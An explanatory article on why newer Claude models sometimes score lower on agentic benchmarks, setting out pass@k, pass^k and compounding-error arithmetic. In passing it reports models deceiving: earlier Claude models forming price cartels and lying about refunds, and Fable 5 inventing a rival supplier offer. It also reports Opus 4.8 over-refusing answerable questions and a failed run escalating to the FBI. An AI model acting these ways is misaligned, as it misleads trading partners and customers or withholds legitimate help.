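# When a newer AI model scores lower on agentic benchmarks: telling unreliability from lack of capability

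## What a benchmark score adds together

An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI model must complete by using tools over many steps, such as looking up records, editing files, running programs or writing to a customer. A grader checks the outcomes, and the model's score is the share of successes. A newer model usually scores higher than the one it replaces. When it scores lower, it may be able to solve fewer tasks, or it may be able to solve as many or more but less reliably, since one uncorrected mistake in a long task is often enough to fail the whole attempt. Such drops have occurred between successive versions of Claude, a family of language models from the company Anthropic. The newest, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, of 9 November 2026.

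### One task and its grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests models on customer-service work, and one of its airline tasks has all the usual parts of an agentic task. A customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy does not allow the change, so the model has to refuse and propose canceling the reservation and booking again, which the policy does allow. The model has the policy as a text document and thirteen tools, six of which write to the airline's database. The database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the model can see it only through the tools.

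A second language model plays the customer. It follows a private instruction that specifies who the customer is and what they want, and it reveals these details over the conversation. Its wording varies between attempts even though the instruction stays the same.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one final state that counts as correct for the task. It also checks that the model's messages contain any facts the customer needed. Each check yields 0 or 1 and the grade is their product, so there is no partial credit. A model that cancels the right reservation but rebooks with one paid bag too many gets a zero, as does a model that does nothing.

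The grade is a good but imperfect proxy. A model might make a change without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy, and still leave the database in the right state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their grader would pass it. Graders also sometimes fail good solutions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor benchmark, after finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Newer benchmarks keep much the same arrangement. In *T1-Bench* (2026), for instance, a simulated customer talks to a model that searches, books, modifies and cancels.

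A run is one complete attempt by a model at one task (published sources also say trial, attempt or rollout). A harness, or scaffold, is the software that passes the model instructions, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. A language model only produces text, so without a harness its request for a cancellation would have no effect. A score therefore always belongs to a model and a harness together. Anthropic distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records the steps and computes the grades.

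*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) is useful for a plain comparison because its airline results for 14 models all come from one harness. On 50 of the τ-bench airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, scored 44%, a net difference of five tasks. The two percentages don't show whether Opus 4 was unable to do those tasks or would have passed some of them on a second try.

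### Capability and reliability

Suppose a model attempts the basic economy task ten times and passes seven times. The runs differ because the model and the simulated customer both sample their words from probability distributions. The model's success rate on a task is the probability that it passes in a single run, and the best estimate from these ten runs is 70%. The same model might have a success rate of 20% or 99% on another task.

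A model's capability is the set of tasks it can solve in at least some runs, under a stated harness, budget and number of runs. The number of runs matters because a few runs can easily miss a task that the model rarely solves. If a model passes a task once in a hundred runs on average, an evaluator who tries the task five times has a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of seeing no pass, and may well conclude that the model can't solve it.

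Reliability is how dependably a model solves the tasks it can solve, across repeated runs and small changes in conditions. Consistency is reliability across repeated runs under identical conditions, and robustness is reliability under disturbances, such as a reservation lookup that times out, a date in an unfamiliar format, or a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Both terms follow *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which borrows its scheme from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper also counts predictability (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds) and safety (how bad the consequences are when it fails) as parts of reliability. A pass-or-fail grade measures neither of these directly, so consistency and robustness are the properties that matter for explaining a score.

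Rabanser and colleagues treat all of these properties as independent of capability, so a strong model can be erratic even where a weak one is perfectly steady on the few tasks it can do.

"Robustness" also commonly means resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in a web page or email that the model reads during its task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the long report documenting its tests of the model, uses the word this way in its chapter on agentic safety. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust in this sense than Claude Opus 4.7. That result doesn't show how well Opus 4.8 copes with a lookup that times out. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their measurements.

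### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

The usual headline score is pass@1, the success rate averaged over all tasks. With T tasks and a success rate of p_t on task t,

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Evaluators often run each task several times and average the results. Anthropic averaged five runs per task for most of Opus 4.8's scores. The extra runs make the estimate steadier, but they still estimate the same average. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, five runs at each of 89 tasks gave 445 pass-or-fail results, which were published as a single score of 74.6%.

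Two other measures keep more of the information in repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model passes in at least one of k runs. It rises with k and serves as an estimate of what the model can do. It comes from code generation, where a programmer can let a model try several times and use automatic tests to pick out an attempt that works. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share of tasks that a model passes in every one of k runs. It falls as k grows and serves as an estimate of what the model does dependably. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work like customer service, where a company has to handle the same request correctly over and over. If the runs are independent, the expected values are

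$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

With k = 1 both reduce to pass@1. (In practice evaluators do not know p_t and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs.)

Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate per run, whose chance of passing all three of three runs (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. This calculation is right for a single task, or for a benchmark where every task has the same success rate. But a model can also score 75% by always passing three quarters of the tasks and always failing the rest, and its pass^3 is then 75% too. So you can't tell how reliable a model is from its benchmark score alone.

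Real results fall between these extremes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored about 61% on the retail tasks of τ-bench, and Yao and colleagues reported a pass^8 of about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had a 61% chance of passing each task, and 61% if it always passed some tasks and always failed the rest. So it must have passed some tasks almost every time and many others only some of the time.

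### An invented example with 100 tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The old model can solve 60 of them, each with a 95% success rate, and never passes the other 40, so its expected score is 60 × 0.95 = 57. The new model can solve the same 60 tasks and 20 more, but each with only a 60% success rate, so its expected score is 80 × 0.60 = 48. The new model scores nine points lower even though it can solve every task the old model can.

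The new model loses 60 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 21 points on the 60 tasks that both models can solve and gains 20 × 0.60 = 12 points on the 20 tasks that only it can solve, for a net loss of nine points. To match the old model's score, it would need a success rate of about 71% on the 80 tasks it can solve.

Now add a narrow model that passes 48 of the tasks in every run and never passes the other 52. The expected values, in percent, are these:

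| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@10 | pass^3 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 60 tasks at 95% | 57.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| New: 80 tasks at 60% | 48.0 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 17.3 | 0.5 |
| Narrow: 48 tasks at 100% | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |

The best model depends on the use. A programmer who can check the answers and allow a second try is already better off with the new model than the old one, since its pass@2 is 67% against 60%. An airline that needs the same request handled correctly ten times in a row would do badly with the new model.

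The new model and the narrow model have the same headline score for opposite reasons. Compared with the old model, the new one has become unreliable, while the narrow one solves fewer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues object that average success rates in general do not separate an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Their measure of outcome consistency averages (2p_t − 1)² over tasks. This term is 1 for a task that a model always or never passes and 0 for one it passes half the time. The average is 0.89 for the old model, 0.23 for the new one and 1 for the narrow one. Since a task that a model always fails also scores 1, the measure is only informative alongside some measure of what the model can solve.

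The example is much simpler than a real benchmark, where success rates can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and a newer model may gain some tasks and lose others. It shows that a model can improve in capability and still score lower, but it is not evidence that any actual drop happened this way.

### Five explanations for a lower score

There are five things that can make a newer model score lower, and several of them may be at work in the same result.

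1. Chance. Both scores rest on a limited number of tasks and runs, so a model whose success rates have not changed at all will still score a little differently each time. On a 50-task benchmark with one run per task, every lucky or unlucky run moves the score by two points.

2. A changed or unsuitable test setup. The harness, the time limit, the grader or the tasks may differ between the two tests, or may suit one model worse than the other. Anthropic first measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% on CORE-Bench. It turned out that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs and a move to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. A faulty setup can flatter a model as well: Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* relates how a newer model's habit of limiting its database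 queries happened to sidestep a defect in the harness, and how much of its apparent improvement disappeared once an Anthropic engineer had repaired the defect.

3. A change in what the model is willing to do. A newer model may decline a task, or stop and ask, where its predecessor went ahead. There is a clear case outside agentic testing, on a question-answering test for social bias. On the questions whose passages contain the answer, Anthropic measured Opus 4.8 at 72.1% correct, against 81.3% for Opus 4.7, and about 97% of the wrong answers were "cannot be determined". Anthropic reads this as over-refusal, because Opus 4.8 had enough information to answer.

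4. Lower reliability. The newer model can still solve the tasks but passes them in a smaller share of its runs, like the new model in the example. Pass^k falls while pass@k, for a large enough k, holds steady or rises.

5. Lower capability. The newer model no longer solves some tasks that the older one could, however many runs the evaluator can afford, and pass@k falls too. A long row of failures is not proof of this on its own. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of a hundred runs, the usual cause is a broken task. If the older model passed the same task under the same conditions, the task is evidently solvable, but the harness may still suit the newer model badly.

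## Cases in which a later Claude model scored lower

In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 earned little more than a quarter of what its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, had earned on Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Other recent drops are smaller or affect only part of a benchmark. Published accounts usually give an average score and some explanation of it, but seldom the results of individual runs, which readers need to tell an unreliable model from a less capable one.

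### One long task instead of many short ones

Backlund and Petersson (2025) introduced the original version of the test in *Vending-Bench*, a paper from their company, Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks for wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email, and instructs a second agent that stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from prices, the day of the week and the weather.

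The task is hard because of its length, not because of any single step. A run has up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The model can read only the latest 30,000 tokens at any time, so it has to keep notes on the rest. A run ends early if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold goods.

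Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average over five runs, $2,218, against $844 for a person who did the task once. Its worst run ended with $476, and only three of its five runs made a profit. Those three must have averaged nearly $3,400. If one of them had also failed, the five-run average would have dropped by about a quarter, to roughly $1,640, even with no change in the other two profitable runs.

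Most of the failed runs began with the same mistake. The model read the expected delivery date in an order confirmation and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, although they could come later in the day. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to stock. A person would have waited or checked again. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed, declared it closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another run, it blamed poor sales on the machine's location and looked for permits for a new one. The same model ran the business profitably in other runs under identical conditions, so it was able to do the task but did not do it consistently.

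The paper doesn't include results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4, so it can't show whether those later models did worse. Its results do show how much of a five-run average can come from one or two runs.

### Opus 4.8 against Opus 4.7

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the money balance at the end. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the leaderboard, says the headline score is an average over five runs. It also reports the developers' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than even the best models earn.

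Anthropic published final balances for both models at two effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts:

| Effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

The extra reasoning at Max raised Opus 4.7's result by about $3,000 and lowered Opus 4.8's by about $2,800, so the size of the drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic says High is the default for Opus 4.8, so the worst result comes from a setting that users have to choose.

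Pass@k and pass^k do not apply directly to a balance in dollars, because it is not a pass or a fail. The best of several runs can take the place of pass@k, and the worst can take the place of pass^k. Anthropic gives neither, and it does not report the number of runs or a measure of spread. Suppose Opus 4.8 had averaged about $3,000 over five runs at Max. If all five had ended with about that amount, this would suggest that it could no longer earn what Opus 4.7 earned, at least under these conditions. If four had ended with $1,000 and one with $11,000, it could still match Opus 4.7 but would rarely do so.

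### Explanations for the drop

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, often left its machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which models compete for the same customers, it priced a Coke well above its competitors' prices and kept the price even when sales stopped. Andon Labs compares these failures to the behavior of much weaker models.

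Anthropic attributes the poor bargaining and the payments to scammers to a change in training. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents, but left this training out for Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to dishonest behavior. The explanation fits these failures well, because you would expect them from a model without such practice. It does not obviously account for the empty machine or the endless rewriting of notes. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also differ in other ways, so a direct test would compare two versions of Opus 4.8 that differ only in this training.

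**Willingness.** Opus 4.8 had the lower balance, but it was also the more honest of the two models. In earlier tests, recent Claude models, including Opus 4.7, had formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Andon Labs found no deception in Opus 4.8 and less frequent price-fixing. Paying refunds reduces a model's income. Refusing to invent rival offers weakens its bargaining position with suppliers, which may explain part of the difference in purchase prices.

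Honesty seems unlikely to explain most of the drop, though. Paying scammers and leaving the machine empty have nothing to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 also earned nearly twice as much at High as at Max, with no sign that it was less honest at High. In an earlier Arena contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 while refunding its customers and quoting real prices to suppliers, although it did join price cartels. Nobody has published how much money Opus 4.8 lost by refusing to cheat, which would settle the question.

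Andon Labs has a separate hypothesis for the difference between the effort settings, which is that Opus 4.8 may have forgotten more at Max. When the record of a run grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness compacts it into a shorter version, and details get lost. At Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at High, or as Opus 4.7 did at Max, and its record was compacted more than twice as many times.

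The counts are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because a model that reasons five times as much may also act differently for other reasons. Running Opus 4.8 at Max with more room for its record would be a better test. The original Vending-Bench study gives some reason to doubt the explanation. Backlund and Petersson found that GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one, and that the day a model's memory filled up was only weakly correlated with the day its sales stopped (0.17 across nine models). But their harness dropped the oldest text without rewriting anything, so these findings may not apply here.

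Some of the failures look consistent rather than unreliable. If Opus 4.8 accepts high prices in every run, it is consistently bad at bargaining, and more attempts won't help. The scam payments look more erratic, since one run accounts for more than $9,000 of them. If that run was one of the five at Max, which is not stated, it lowered the average by about $1,800 through those payments. That is less than a quarter of the gap to Opus 4.7, so one loss of that size can't explain the whole drop, but several bad runs with different causes could.

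Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 behaved more consistently across reruns than less capable Claude models in its automated tests of conduct. That consistency doesn't show whether the behavior succeeds, since a model that trusted every scammer would also be very consistent.

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of vending operations, points out that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. It mentions attributing gains and losses to particular actions as one remedy. For Opus 4.8, this would mean dividing the $7,945 shortfall among scam payments, purchase costs, lost sales and refunds, run by run. There is good evidence that Opus 4.8 is worse at bargaining and spotting fraud, and that the Max setting hurts performance in this harness. It is unknown whether the best runs of Opus 4.8 could still match those of Opus 4.7.

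### Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the same test

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, makes the honesty explanation look even weaker. It also earned less than Opus 4.7, at every effort setting, even though it was willing to deceive and had returned to some of the earlier tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model told a supplier about a competing offer that did not exist and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In other business simulations at the company, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's lower earnings are only indirect evidence about Opus 4.8, since the two models were trained differently.

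Fable 5 also responded differently from Opus 4.8 to the effort setting. Lowering it from Max to High did not improve its results much, and its runs all clustered well below Opus 4.7. If "runs" means individual simulated years, the result points to lower capability at this task, because an unreliable model would have had at least a few good years. If it means the averages at each setting, the variation between years within a setting is unknown. Andon Labs does not explain the low balance, but Fable 5 set a record on another test, Blueprint-Bench, so the cause did not hold it back on every task.

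The decline did not last. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives a record average balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, slightly above Opus 4.7's $10,937. However, the article describes a competitive test, so the two figures may not be comparable.

### Toolathlon: a higher score with less consistency

Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office, e-commerce and research tasks, gives more information than a single balance per run because Anthropic ran each task three times and published pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3. A task takes about 20 turns on average and passes only if the resulting files and records are exactly right.

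The headline score rose slightly, from 59.3% for Opus 4.7 to 59.9% for Opus 4.8, and pass@3 rose from 66.7% to 67.6%. Pass^3 fell from 52.8% to 48.1%. Because each model had exactly 324 runs, you can work back from these percentages to the number of tasks behind them:

| Tasks passed in | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| all three runs | 57 | 52 |
| two runs | 6 | 17 |
| one run | 9 | 4 |
| no run | 36 | 35 |

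Compared with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 had fewer tasks that it passed on all three runs and many more that it passed on two of three. Opus 4.8 passed 194 runs in total, and Opus 4.7 passed 192. Lower consistency would produce this pattern. The drop can't reflect a general loss of capability, since Opus 4.8 solved at least as many tasks as its predecessor.

But the shift is small. A model with a 95% success rate on a task has a 14% chance of failing at least one of three runs, so a few tasks can easily leave the top row by bad luck. The bottom row is less informative than it looks, because roughly a quarter of the tasks (about 27) are impossible to pass as published. Anthropic left these tasks in and does not explain the lower pass^3.

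*Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, describes better consistency as the model's main improvement over Opus 4.7 on FrontierSWE, a software-engineering benchmark. Opus 4.8 therefore did not become less consistent in general.

The Toolathlon scores are comparable because Anthropic tested all the models under one configuration. MCP Atlas tests models on tasks that need many tool calls across several services. Its scores aren't all comparable, because its maintainer, Scale AI, changed the setup in April 2026 to a limit of 100 tool calls and an updated judge. Anthropic now gives scores of 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 79.1% for Opus 4.7 and 82.2% for Opus 4.8. It gives none for Claude Opus 4.5, so readers can't tell from these scores whether Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5. Any score for Opus 4.5 from before the change would come from a different setup.

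### Sonnet 5: worse at design, better at upgrades

A newer model can also get worse at one kind of work while it improves at another. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 over 150 runs in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. In twelve scenarios, the task was to produce a software architecture on Microsoft's cloud. In the other three, it was to upgrade an existing project built with SharePoint Framework, a Microsoft toolkit for extending its document-sharing software. Each model ran each scenario five times, and a language model graded every run against yes-or-no criteria.

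Both models attempted the right task in 75% of runs on the architecture scenarios, but Sonnet 5 was worse at following established conventions. On the nine scenarios where both produced usable output, it scored 78% on this measure and Sonnet 4.6 scored 90%. Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Sonnet 5 in eight of the nine.

Microsoft singled out a scenario about analyzing data from connected devices because it showed the clearest gap. Sonnet 4.6 passed the quality checks in four of five runs and Sonnet 5 in one. Since Sonnet 5 passed once, it can evidently produce an acceptable design, and its lower count looks like unreliability. But with only five runs each, two equally good models that passed five of the ten runs between them would still split at least this unevenly about one time in five. Choosing the scenario for its large gap also makes it more likely that chance contributed to the difference.

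Sonnet 5's token use also varied widely. One run of that same scenario used 6.6 million tokens and another used 16,000, while most Sonnet 4.6 runs on simple architecture tasks used between 14,000 and 45,000. The uneven effort may have caused the uneven quality, but Microsoft does not match token use to quality for the architecture scenarios, so readers can't check whether the short runs were also the bad ones.

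On the project upgrades, Sonnet 5 attempted the right task in every run and Sonnet 4.6 in only 60%. Most of this difference comes from one scenario that Sonnet 4.6 failed consistently. The user asked for version 1.22.0, but in all five runs Sonnet 4.6 installed version 1.22.1, which it had found in the documentation. Sonnet 5 had one run that used 69 million tokens, discovered undocumented migration steps and met 21 of 30 criteria. Its other runs did not investigate as deeply, so the newer model showed a capability that it could not reproduce reliably.

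Microsoft's conclusion that upgrades help on some work and hurt on other work doesn't explain the results. Both models ran at their default effort settings, and the article's author told a reader that other settings might give different results. The lack of tests at other settings is a serious gap in the comparison, given the reversal Opus 4.8 showed between High and Max.

### Haiku 5.5: more facts lost when it maintains the memory

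The compaction hypothesis for Opus 4.8 assumes that a model can hurt its own performance when it condenses its records. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. Their benchmark, AgingBench, puts an agent through 50 sessions of conversation, about 122,000 tokens in all, and plants facts along the way, such as a budget or a project decision. At ten checkpoints, the agent must answer questions about these facts. A program, not a language model, checks the answers against a key.

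The experiments include two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and the newer Haiku 5.5. Both belong to Anthropic's tier of small models. The comparison therefore avoids a change of tier, which a move from a Sonnet model to an Opus model would bring with it. The share of facts missing from memory at the last checkpoint depended on how the memory worked:

| Memory system | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
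| Summarize | 22% | 60% |
| Consolidating | 30% | 88% |
| Self-managed notes | 17% | 1% |
| Plain retrieval of the original text | 0% | 0% |

Haiku 5.5 lost far more facts than Haiku 4.5 with Summarize and Consolidating, the two systems that keep rewriting a limited memory, but it lost almost none with notes that it managed itself. It was also better at using the facts that remained. Under Consolidating, its accuracy on them fell by 23 points over the sessions, compared with 59 points for Haiku 4.5.

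At session 30, Zhu and colleagues also replaced the model that wrote the memory but kept the model that read it, and compared the outcome with a paired run without the change. Taken together with the losses above, their figures indicate that handing a Consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 lowered the share of stored facts that survived by 64 percentage points. The reverse change had almost no effect, presumably because Haiku 5.5 had already lost most of the facts. The researchers conclude that the result depends on how the new model writes memory, not on its overall strength. Upgrading the model inside a working agent can therefore damage records that the previous model had kept intact, even when the new model is better overall.

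"Reliability" in the paper means how well an agent holds up over its working life, not how consistent it is across repeated runs. Each figure averages 18 timelines, three for each of six subject areas. Repeated runs over one timeline would show whether Haiku 5.5 drops the same facts every time or different ones. The loss would be a predictable limit of this model and memory together if the facts were the same, and a lack of consistency if they differed.

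The table sets out the comparisons with the explanations on offer and the evidence that is still missing.

| Comparison | Result | Explanation offered | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, Vending-Bench 2 | $10,937 to $2,992 at Max; $7,971 to $5,787 at High | Anthropic: removal of business training. Andon Labs: more memory compactions at Max | Balance of each run; losses by cause; a test at Max with more room for the record |
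| Opus 4.7 to Fable 5, Vending-Bench 2 | Lower at every effort setting | None | Balance of each run |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, Toolathlon | pass^3 52.8% to 48.1%; pass@1 and pass@3 slightly up | None | More than three runs per task; results for each task |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, MCP Atlas | No comparable pair of scores | None | Opus 4.5 under the April 2026 setup |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, architecture scenarios | Quality 90% to 78% | Microsoft: upgrades help some work and hurt other work | Results for every scenario; more runs; matched effort settings |
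| Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5, AgingBench with Consolidating memory | Facts lost 30% to 88% | Zhu and colleagues: the effect follows the model's role in writing the memory | Repeated runs of the same timeline |

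## How small errors add up over a long run

If a task has 100 steps and any mistake is fatal, a model that gets 99% of its steps right will fail most of its runs. This compounding is the simplest way for unreliability to lower an agentic score, and we can use the same calculation to work out which small differences between two models would be enough to cause a large drop. Real runs differ from this calculation in several ways, and some of those differences look like unreliability but are limits of capability.

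### Errors, repairs and extra steps

Suppose that all n steps of a task must succeed and that the model makes an error on each step with probability e, whatever happened before. A run then succeeds with probability

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

Over a 100-step task, a model with an error rate of 0.5% per step succeeds about 61% of the time, and a model with an error rate of 1% succeeds about 37% of the time. An evaluator who tested only single steps would measure success rates of 99.5% and 99%, and might well call the two models equal.

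A drop of this kind would come entirely from unreliability, because a model with a 37% success rate on every task would still pass about 99% of the tasks at least once in ten runs.

Agents can also notice and repair their errors, for example when a program they have written fails its tests. If a model repairs a share r of its errors, a step turns out well with probability (1 − e) + er, so the formula becomes

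$$P = \bigl(1-e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With e at 1% and r at 80%, the effective error rate is 0.2%, and about 82% of 100-step runs succeed. If r falls to 60%, only 67% do. A newer model could therefore lose 15 points just by checking its work less carefully, while making exactly as many errors as its predecessor. (The formula treats repairs as free. If each one took five extra steps, the 82% would become about 81%.)

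A newer model can also be better at each step and still score lower because it takes more steps. An old model that gets 99% of its steps right and needs 40 of them succeeds about 67% of the time. A new model that gets 99.2% right but takes 80 steps succeeds about 53% of the time, and it would have to finish in 50 steps to match the old one. But if the new model uses the extra steps for checks that catch half of its errors, its success rate over 80 steps is about 73%, which is higher than the old model's.

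Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the first formula around to get the longest task that a model completes at a given success rate s:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

For a 50% success rate, the formula gives a task length of about 69 steps when the error rate per step is 1%, and about 693 steps when it is 0.1%. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that tiny gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. The same holds for losses. If a model's step accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, it can manage tasks only half as long at the same success rate.

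### The half-life of an agent

Steps are hard to count because two models may divide the same task differently. METR, a research organization in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which credits much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, then finds where the curve crosses 50% and 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the results up to date and warns that a two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs, not the time the model works. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster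 than people.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding formula to these data with minutes in place of steps. On his reading, a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, calls this chance the hazard. With a constant hazard, success falls off like the radioactivity of an isotope, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

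$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The formula also gives every other horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times as long, the 90% horizon is about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long.

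Ord found that this curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that figure, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured value was 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

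People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the pattern may arise because the pool mixed people of different ability.

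### Claude Opus 4.5 as a test case

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life formula badly. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite of 170 tasks was 289 minutes (METR, 2026). With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but the estimate from the same suite was 27 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, the formula predicts a 6% failure rate, while METR's curve gives 20%.

Some of the gap may be noise. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon was wide, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, because the suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. At the bottom of that interval, the predicted 80% horizon is 35 minutes, which isn't far from 27 minutes. METR later added longer tasks and estimated the 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with a narrower interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

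At least one other model probably had a longer 80% horizon than Opus 4.5 despite a shorter 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon of the models METR re-examined, so any of them that beat it at 80% would be an example. Ord calls its 80% performance only average in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which suggests that some did. The most likely candidate is OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a 50% horizon of 173 minutes on the same suite. METR's comparison of its old and new suites doesn't include 80% horizons, so it can't confirm the reversal. But to beat Opus 4.5's 27 minutes, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max needed an 80% horizon only 16% as long as its 50% horizon, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 25% as long.

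If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also came in at 25%, its 80% horizon would be 43 minutes, and its curve would cross that of Opus 4.5. METR's type of curve would then give these success rates:

| Length of task for a person | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, if its 80% horizon is 43 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 92% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 26% |

Opus 4.5 would rank second on a benchmark of short tasks but first on one of long tasks. So a newer model can score lower than its predecessor despite having a longer 50% horizon, if most of the benchmark's tasks are much shorter than that horizon.

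### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Opus 4.5 fails a fifth of its runs on tasks of about 27 minutes, which are short by its standards. This could mean that it is unreliable, but a curve of this shape can also come from a model that is quite reliable on most tasks and almost always fails a few.

A hypothetical model can't do 16% of tasks at any length, perhaps because it misreads them or lacks some piece of knowledge. On the rest it has a constant hazard of failure, so its success rate halves with every 386 minutes of task length. Its overall success rate at length t is then 0.84 × 2^(−t/386), which gives a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the same as Opus 4.5. But on the tasks it can do, its 80% horizon is just over two hours. The example is exaggerated, because strong models rarely fail 16% of one-minute tasks, but milder differences in difficulty between tasks bend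 the curve of success rate against task length in the same way.

Repeated runs can distinguish these cases. If every 27-minute task had an 80% success rate, two runs of the same task would both pass 64% of the time. With the invented model, they would both pass 76% of the time, because its failures are concentrated on certain tasks.

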